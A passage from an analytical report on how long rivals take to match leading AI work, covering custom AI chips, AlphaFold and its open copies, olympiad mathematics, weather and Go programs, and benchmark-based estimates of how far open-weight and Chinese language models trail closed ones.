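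Demand has since grown enormously. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs in the next two years. At that scale, even a small saving per chip pays for a design team. Microsoft announced its Maia chip and OpenAI began work on its Jalapeño chip within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is roughly the timing one would expect if they had waited mainly because of cost.

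This explanation fits Amazon less well, because Amazon had an enormous cloud business, began early and kept trying. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon was on its way to a competitive chip but did not yet have one. A year later it nicknamed the third-generation Trainium "the Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's line of cheap household goods. In late 2026, nearly six years after Amazon announced Trainium, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) concluded that the company had finally proven itself.

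Rivals could buy chips from Nvidia, which explains much of the delay before they started making their own and why Meta and Microsoft did not make training chips a priority. It does not explain why Amazon needed several generations to make a good one. Six years is a better estimate of how long the job takes a rich company that tries, though Amazon could also buy from Nvidia and may have spent less on Trainium than it otherwise would have.

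Huawei faced much more pressure. The United States restricted its access to American technology from May 2019 and banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022. Huawei trained a very large model on its own chips at least four years sooner than Meta or Microsoft could have. But it had announced its chips before any of these restrictions, so the pressure may have sped up a project it was already pursuing.

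### The position in late 2026

Google has begun to sell TPUs as well as rent them. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, July 2026) describes the shift from a cloud service to a hardware business. Meta, which has been designing its own accelerators for years, is one of the buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

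Three more deals became public within two days in late October. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to rent them out. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that about $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to TPUs.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, says Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next largest cloud company's. *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reports this and a Morgan Stanley forecast that direct TPU sales will reach $84 billion in 2027. Kurian was speaking to investors, and his claim cannot be properly checked against Amazon's figures. *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (金融界, 2026) reports that Amazon's in-house chips now bring in more than $25 billion a year, but Amazon also makes general-purpose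 processors and networking chips, so its AI chip, Trainium, accounts for only part of that revenue.

In SemiAnalysis's public inference tests, Amazon's Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system. That result depends on each company's prices as well as the hardware, and it does not show how Trainium3 compares in training or against the latest TPUs. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) lists its targets as ten times the computing speed of Trainium3, but only five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity. As the first TPU showed, a chip cannot use all of its arithmetic capacity when its memory supplies data too slowly, so many models would gain less than tenfold.

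Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, about a year after Google began selling TPUs. The lag in selling chips to outsiders has thus shrunk from years to months. Huawei started before both companies and has sold its chips since 2019.

OpenAI is still at an early stage with its own chip, Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that only a limited number of systems will be running by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others because the chip is not for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* predicts that Microsoft will buy 40 per cent of the chips. OpenAI is already developing a second generation and planning a third, and Anthropic is looking into a chip of its own.

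Companies designing their own AI chips can now rent or buy the hardware that was supposed to give Google its lead. They still have a reason to design chips, since Nvidia and Google both make a profit on theirs, but they can train leading models without waiting for their own chips to succeed.

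## AlphaFold and DeepMind's other science systems

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists and drug designers want to know it. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but working out its shape in the laboratory takes months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) counted about 100,000 proteins with known shapes and billions with known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

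Evolution provides some of the best clues. Many species have versions of the same protein with slightly different sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one tends to accompany a mutation in the other that preserves the fit. A *multiple sequence alignment* lists the related sequences one above another, so a program can look for positions that change together and infer that they are close in space.

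### The CASP contest

Researchers test their methods every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers obtain newly solved structures before publication and send contestants only the sequences, typically with a three-week deadline, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures. Contestants can't look up the answers or show only their successes, so CASP results are much better evidence of a lead than a company's own demonstration.

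The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If a prediction has 55 per cent of these atoms within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores (55 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 82.5.

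DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 round of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations they score above the average on each protein, added up over all the proteins. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 52.8 in the hardest category and the runner-up 36.6. About a year later, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published trRosetta, which did better on the same proteins.

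In 2020 DeepMind entered a completely different system, AlphaFold 2, and won by a much larger margin. Contestants were anonymous during the judging, and DeepMind was group 427. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked in August that group 427 had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60.

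| Measure at CASP in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the chain's position | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Average TM-score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 targets unlike any known structure | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Summed standard deviations above average | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The TM-score is another measure of similarity, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 generally means that the overall fold is right. The averages in the table were calculated in *Protein Structure Prediction*, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports the totals in the last row. Baker's group, the runner-up, had done well by the usual standard, since most of its predictions had roughly the right fold, but a drug designer needs to know where individual atoms are.

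### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, the known structures of a few related proteins. From these it builds two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other stores, for every pair of amino acids, the network's current estimate of their relative positions.

A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, then revises both tables. It passes information from the alignment to the pair table in every block, whereas earlier networks did so only once. The pair table also affects how the network reads the alignment, so a better guess about the protein's shape can change which evolutionary clues the network attends to.

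The Evoformer also accounts for geometry. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. To update its entry for A and C, the network uses the entries for A and B and for B and C, and it does the same for every other triangle that includes A and C. This doesn't force the entries to be consistent, but it makes it easy for the network to learn to make them so.

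The last part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into atomic positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The chain can break temporarily during this process, so the module can adjust every region at once without keeping the pieces joined. The whole network then runs again on its own output, three more times in the contest version. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

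DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have solved, and on large sequence databases that were public or that DeepMind released. The trained network then predicted the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins. DeepMind kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real structures, which considerably improved accuracy.

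Training one model took about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, or 64 chips, a sixteenth of a standard 1,024-chip system. DeepMind must have spent much more on experiments that led to the final design, but a large university could have afforded the final run. The data were also public, so rivals in late 2020 mainly lacked the design.

### Seven months without the code

DeepMind revealed its result on 30 November 2020 and published the paper and code on 15 July 2021. In the meantime, rivals had more than the demonstration to work from, because DeepMind had outlined its approach in a talk at the CASP conference. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five ideas they took from the talk, including starting from the raw alignment and training the whole network at once, but they did not know how DeepMind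 had combined these ideas.

Baek and colleagues in Baker's laboratory tried many network designs. They first built a network that passed information between sequences and pairs of amino acids, as AlphaFold 2 does, and it did considerably better than trRosetta. Then they added a third track for positions in space, which exchanged information with the other two throughout the calculation, and called the result RoseTTAFold.

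RoseTTAFold clearly beat every 2020 contestant except AlphaFold 2 on the CASP proteins. The proteins' structures were public by then, so this was weaker evidence than a blind test. But RoseTTAFold also entered CAMEO, a continuous blind contest, on 15 May 2021, and over the next five weeks it outperformed all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. Its predictions were also accurate enough for researchers to solve four protein structures from X-ray data they had been unable to interpret with any known structure.

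An academic laboratory had closed much of the gap in five and a half months. RoseTTAFold did not reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and Baek and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: their hardware limited the size of the network, their design or training objective was worse, or DeepMind used far more computing for each prediction. DeepMind had reported running several GPUs for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU. The third reason is unlikely, because Jumper and colleagues later found that they could drop the part of the prediction procedure that used the most computing with almost no loss of accuracy, after which a protein of 384 amino acids took about a minute.

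Nobody knows how much longer rivals would have taken to fully match AlphaFold 2, because the two papers came out on the same day and DeepMind released its code with its paper. From then on, laboratories that wanted AlphaFold 2's accuracy could download the system.

### What OpenFold needed to retrain it

DeepMind released the trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code or the millions of alignments used in training. Outsiders could predict structures on the first day but couldn't easily adapt the system to a new task. DeepMind itself made AlphaFold-Multimer by retraining the system on groups of proteins that bind to each other.

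OpenFold, an academic project with partners in industry, rebuilt the missing parts. The alignments took the most work, because a single one can take several hours to compute. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of more than 16 million alignments, which took over four million hours of computation. A thousand processors would need five and a half months to do this. Training then took about 50,000 GPU hours, or about seven weeks on the project's 44 GPUs.

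The OpenFold project released its data in June 2022 and its paper, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues' *OpenFold* (2022), on 22 November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper and almost exactly two years after DeepMind demonstrated the system. On 90 protein sections from the 2022 CASP contest, OpenFold averaged a GDT_TS of 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

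OpenFold matches AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but it depended heavily on DeepMind's work. It copied AlphaFold 2's design exactly. It also used AlphaFold 2's trained model to predict about 270,000 extra structures for its training set, because first training a separate model to do this would have cost too much.

Retraining the system also let the group find out what had made it so good. The 2024 version of *OpenFold*, by Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, describes an experiment in which they trained the system on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 per cent of the usual number. It scored 0.64 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, scored 0.62 at CASP in 2018. The comparison favours the newer system because CASP proteins are harder than most, but it is good evidence that DeepMind's advance came more from a better design than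 from extra data.

The experiments also suggest that a rival could have tested designs quickly. OpenFold reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, or a day and a half on 44 GPUs. According to theories of imitation, rivals should catch up quickly when small, cheap runs predict the results of full ones, and this may be why Baker's laboratory got so far in a few months.

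### Who won CASP afterwards

AlphaFold 2 lost its lead at the next CASP, in 2022, mostly to groups that used it. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, ranked 118 groups and found that most of the best had built on AlphaFold 2, by giving it larger or more varied alignments or by generating many predictions and choosing the best. The highest-placed method that was entirely independent of AlphaFold 2, a new version of RoseTTAFold, came 28th. The best method that relied on a protein language model, which learns from individual sequences without an alignment, came 74th.

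The ranking shows that two years after the demonstration, the winners had not matched AlphaFold 2 independently. RoseTTAFold's 28th place doesn't prove that it was still worse than AlphaFold 2, because standard runs of AlphaFold 2 also fell short of the leaders, and many of the groups between RoseTTAFold and the leaders were adding their own work to DeepMind's.

The same was true in 2024, when most groups used AlphaFold 2 and nearly half used its successor, AlphaFold 3, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Groups that used neither did modestly worse. Little room for improvement remained on single proteins, because at least one group got the overall fold right for every target.

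Open code helped the field most with complexes, in which several proteins bind together. At CASP in 2020, contestants produced a successful model for 31 per cent of the complexes. Two years later, with AlphaFold-Multimer available to everyone, they did so for 90 per cent. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and notes that DeepMind did not compete in 2024.

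They also describe an exception, in complexes between an antibody and its target. These are the hardest to predict because the two proteins did not evolve together, so an alignment contains few clues about how they fit. In 2024 a group called kozakovvajda succeeded on more than 60 per cent of them, far ahead of AlphaFold 3, with a traditional method that tries many ways of docking one protein against another. There were only eight such targets, so luck may have helped. If the result holds up, a rival used a different method to beat DeepMind's newest system at one important task within months of its release.

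### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to one another and to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published the method in May 2024 without code. Outsiders could use it through a website, which limited them to 20 jobs a day at the time of that year's CASP. The code followed in November 2024, as *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) notes, but the licence remained restrictive. According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), the trained parameters were still available only from DeepMind in November 2026, and users could not use the outputs commercially.

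Drug companies therefore had a strong reason to want a substitute, and several groups built one from the published description. The start-up and academic projects Chai-1 and Boltz-1 came first, followed by Protenix from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The table gives their success rates on *FoldBench*, a shared test of 1,522 structures. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected these results and added ByteDance's later model.

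| Model | First paper | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Two proteins | Antibody and target | Protein and small molecule | Protein and DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 0 | 72.9% | 47.9% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Chai-1 | October 2024 | 5 | 68.5% | 23.6% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | 68.3% | 33.5% | 55.0% | 71.0% |
| Protenix | January 2025 | 8 | 71.5% | 41.0% | 62.3% | 71.4% |
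| SeedFold | December 2025 | 19 | 74.0% | 53.2% | 63.1% | 72.6% |

Within six months, rivals were less than five percentage points behind AlphaFold 3 on pairs of proteins, but Chai-1 succeeded only half as often as AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Protenix was closer, but it took more than eight months to reach the scores in the table, which come from a later version than the one in its first paper.

SeedFold was the first model in the table to beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, after 19 months. The lead is about nine of 172 complexes and could easily be due to chance. A second version of SeedFold narrowly beat AlphaFold 3 on small molecules, at 66.5 per cent, but lost on antibodies. Neither version matched AlphaFold 3 on DNA. SeedFold also relied heavily on AlphaFold 2, which predicted 26.4 million of the structures used to train it, while only 180,540 came from experiments.

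In independent tests, the early copies did not fully match AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared AlphaFold 3 with Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on three kinds of immune complexes, with 100 predictions for each complex, and found it generally better on all three. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* reached the same conclusion for antibodies. Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, came closer, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* still placed it slightly below AlphaFold 3.

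OpenFold took longer because it again set out to release everything, including the training data. The OpenFold Consortium published a preview of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, almost 18 months after AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold3 Team's software page, *OpenFold's Biological Structure Prediction Model based on DeepMind's AlphaFold 3* (2025), then still listed full parity as a future feature. The consortium released a larger update, with the training data, on 13 March 2026. It described the updated model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks but said that performance on antibodies still needed work.

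### Isomorphic Labs and the position in 2026

By late 2026 several open models had probably passed AlphaFold 3. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports that a newer Protenix, trained under comparable conditions, outperformed AlphaFold 3 on some important tasks. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* tested three others, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, and found substantial improvements over AlphaFold 3's published results, including on the antibody part of FoldBench. Tamarind sells access to such models, so it has an interest in their success, but it says it was initially sceptical because many earlier claims to have beaten AlphaFold 3 had failed independent tests.

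These models have caught up with what DeepMind published in 2024, but Alphabet's best system may now be further ahead. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs released scores for its Drug Design Engine, a newer system that it keeps for its own drug development. It reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. Isomorphic published neither the method nor the model, so outsiders can compare scores on public tests but can't run the system on new proteins. Rival models matched AlphaFold 3 on most tasks within two years of its release, but it is unknown how many months or years they are behind Isomorphic's system.

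The change in disclosure also makes the next comparison more informative, because rivals must work out for themselves how to match the Drug Design Engine. AlphaFold 2's rivals could stop trying to match it after seven months, and AlphaFold 3's rivals had a full description from the start.

### Olympiad mathematics

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the system spent up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

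OpenAI passed this score a year later. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of DeepMind's Gemini each solved five olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language and within the human time limit. The lag was at most 12 months and may have been shorter, because the olympiad takes place only once a year. OpenAI used a general reasoning model and did not need to copy AlphaProof.

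By July 2026, two companies outside the usual group of leaders had surpassed the silver DeepMind achieved two years earlier. AFP (2026), in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, had each announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed one, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

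### Weather forecasting

DeepMind was a follower in weather forecasting. Nvidia released a global AI weather model, FourCastNet, in February 2022. Huawei's Pangu-Weather paper, posted that November, reported more accurate forecasts than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. DeepMind's GraphCast paper appeared in late December, about seven weeks after Huawei's. The journal version of Huawei's paper came out in July 2023, and DeepMind's followed in November.

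GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on nearly every measure the two papers shared. The seven weeks between the papers were too short for DeepMind to have built GraphCast in response, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. Working in parallel was easy because the European centre had published decades of reconstructed global weather data, and all three companies trained on it.

DeepMind has a stronger claim to lead in hurricane forecasting. It made an experimental model public in June 2025 and described it in *Nature* in August 2026. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that up to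 6 September it predicted that season's storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Even if no rival has matched the model yet, it had been public for only 18 months by December 2026, too short a time to show that rivals need years to match it.

### Go

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind had published the program's method that January.

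The Chinese company Tencent caught up in about a year. By March 2017 its program Fine Art had won a leading computer Go tournament in Tokyo and was regularly beating top professionals online. The date it caught up is a judgement, because it never played a public match quite like AlphaGo's against Lee. It had clearly reached that level by January 2018, when it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, after giving him a two-stone head start. By then DeepMind had a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, which learned without any human games.

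Open-source programmers were faster still at copying AlphaGo Zero. Within weeks of the paper, volunteers began training Leela Zero on their own computers. In May 2018, seven months after the paper, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program of the same type that had won all 14 of its games against four leading South Korean professionals. Nobody could play it against AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind never released its program. Facebook used about 2,000 GPUs to train ELF OpenGo. In 2019 KataGo, largely the work of one programmer, surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

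### Which matches took years

| Milestone | Leader | First match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2's accuracy without its code | DeepMind, November 2020 | None before DeepMind released the code | more than 7 |
| AlphaFold 2's accuracy in a retrained copy | DeepMind, November 2020 | OpenFold, November 2022 | 24 |
| AlphaFold 3, within five points on pairs of proteins | DeepMind, May 2024 | Chai-1, October 2024 | 5 |
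| AlphaFold 3, better on most protein tasks | DeepMind, May 2024 | SeedFold, December 2025 | 19 |
| Silver-medal score at the mathematical olympiad | DeepMind, July 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025 | at most 12 |
| AI weather model that beats the best conventional one | Huawei, November 2022 | DeepMind, December 2022 | 2 |
| Go program that beats top professionals | DeepMind, March 2016 | Tencent, around March 2017 | about 12 |

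Only AlphaFold took others more than about a year to match, so the mathematics, weather and Go systems don't belong among the slow cases. A retrained copy of AlphaFold 2 appeared two years after the public demonstration and 16 months after the paper. AlphaFold 3 took a little over a year and a half to match, if a match has to outperform it on most protein tasks.

AlphaFold 2 was probably easier to match than the 24-month gap suggests. Anyone could use DeepMind's model for the last 16 of those months, and the people who rebuilt it wanted the freedom to retrain it more than they wanted its accuracy. RoseTTAFold's progress in under six months suggests that rivals might have matched AlphaFold 2 independently in a year or two if DeepMind had kept its method secret. This is a guess, because the best-placed rival no longer needed to match it independently.

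## Language models: how far followers trail on benchmarks

The idea that rivals catch up within months comes mostly from language models. Developers test these models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, so outsiders can compare models without knowing how companies built them. Most published measurements cover two overlapping groups of followers, developers of open-weight models and developers in China. The leaders are American companies whose best models are *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through a service the company controls.

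### How test scores become months

A simple average of test scores is a poor guide to ability, because different models take different tests and a model can look strong by taking easy ones. Evaluators instead estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a formula from the statistics of school exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of completing the task is:

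1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time.

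The research group Epoch AI similarly combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best closed model was last no better than today's best open one. For example, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The best closed models had been at about 150 since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November, so closed models had passed Kimi's level five months before its release. This gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

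Epoch AI repeated the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of four months. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them from many random resamples of the test results. It used a generous definition of a match, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

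An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. The Chinese figure is longer even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the Chinese estimate used a stricter rule, counting scores as equal only if they were within one point. Another is that until mid-2024 the best open models were often American, especially Meta's.

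CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, partly because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Kimi K2.6, released the same week, also scored close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but by the calculation above it was five months behind. Both numbers can be right because the leaders hardly advanced between August and November 2025. A follower that reached GPT-5's level in April 2026 did so eight months after GPT-5's release and five months after the leaders moved past it.

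### Whether matching is getting faster

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. In the first era, developers mainly made models larger. In the second, they trained models to reason at length before answering, and in the third, to work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era, it measures how long open models took to match the first closed model.

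| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era, but three eras are very few for a trend. The 17 months in the first row, counted from the date OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, may also be too high. By May 2024, a Chinese model had passed GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Epoch AI's index, so some open model that SemiAnalysis did not test may have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo before Llama did.

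Leaders have also sped up. By SemiAnalysis' count, they released a new model every 213 days in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. At those rates, leaders would have released 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 more models in the time open models took to match each era's first closed model. Followers now catch up in fewer months but not in fewer model releases, though each release may now be a smaller step.

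A model's lag in matching an older model can be very different from its lag behind the current leader. According to SemiAnalysis, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after 17 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the best closed models on the day of its release. Llama comfortably beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 17-month lag is a poor guide to how far it trailed the leaders of July 2024.

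Models with equal benchmark scores can differ in usefulness. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own set of agentic benchmarks, yet SemiAnalysis' staff preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but mainly to the benchmarks, because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble those in a public test.

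### Public tests and private tests

A follower that concentrates on public tests will seem closer to the leader than it is. One way to check for this is to compare results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks made this comparison using about 110 measurements. For most tests, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of thresholds, spaced five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

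CAISI found a similar contrast for a single model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

This contrast may have explanations other than privacy. When every model scores above 90 per cent on a mathematics test, there is little room for a gap. V4 Pro also scored only 32 per cent, compared with GPT-5.5's 71, on hard hacking challenges drawn from a public platform. Some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the score. Some supposedly private tests are also not fully private.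 OpenAI, for example, had access to part of one mathematics benchmark.

How far a model trails can depend on the skill tested. In the private test of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5, which was about five weeks older. That same week, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 per cent on a government evaluation of hacking ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 was nearly level with the leader on office work, so a private test does not always reveal a large gap.

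It is also unclear whether the gap has been growing. The 17-benchmark analysis found it smallest around January 2025 and wider since, on both public and private tests. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the lag in cybersecurity fell to four to seven months in mid-2026, from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI used fewer of these long simulations, so the seven-month figure is less certain.

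### Models that leaders hold back

Delays before release distort benchmark lags, as they did for GPT-3 and Gopher. The true lag is the lag between releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training ended. SemiAnalysis estimates a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5. If a leader held its model back for 114 days and a follower for 30, a 64-day lag between releases would mean a true lag of 148 days.

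Leaders' safety testing might therefore explain why followers now seem to catch up so fast. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new. If GPT-4's delay was typical of its time, leaders now hold models back for less time than before, so the delays can't explain why matching has become faster. The delays still make each lag look too short. Leaders also never release some models, so the calculation omits them.

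### Measurements from autumn 2026

In the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

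Other groups measured particular skills that autumn. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time. On that measure, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can.

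| Measurement | Month in 2026 | What the models did | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | September | Reasoned about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Mozilla | September | Completed long software tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry | October | Found and exploited security flaws | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | Took a broad range of tests | 3 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | December | Took a broad range of tests | 6 |

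Rivals with closed models can also be close behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 had been released to the public at the start of September, so Google caught up in less than two months.

### How rivals matched GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1

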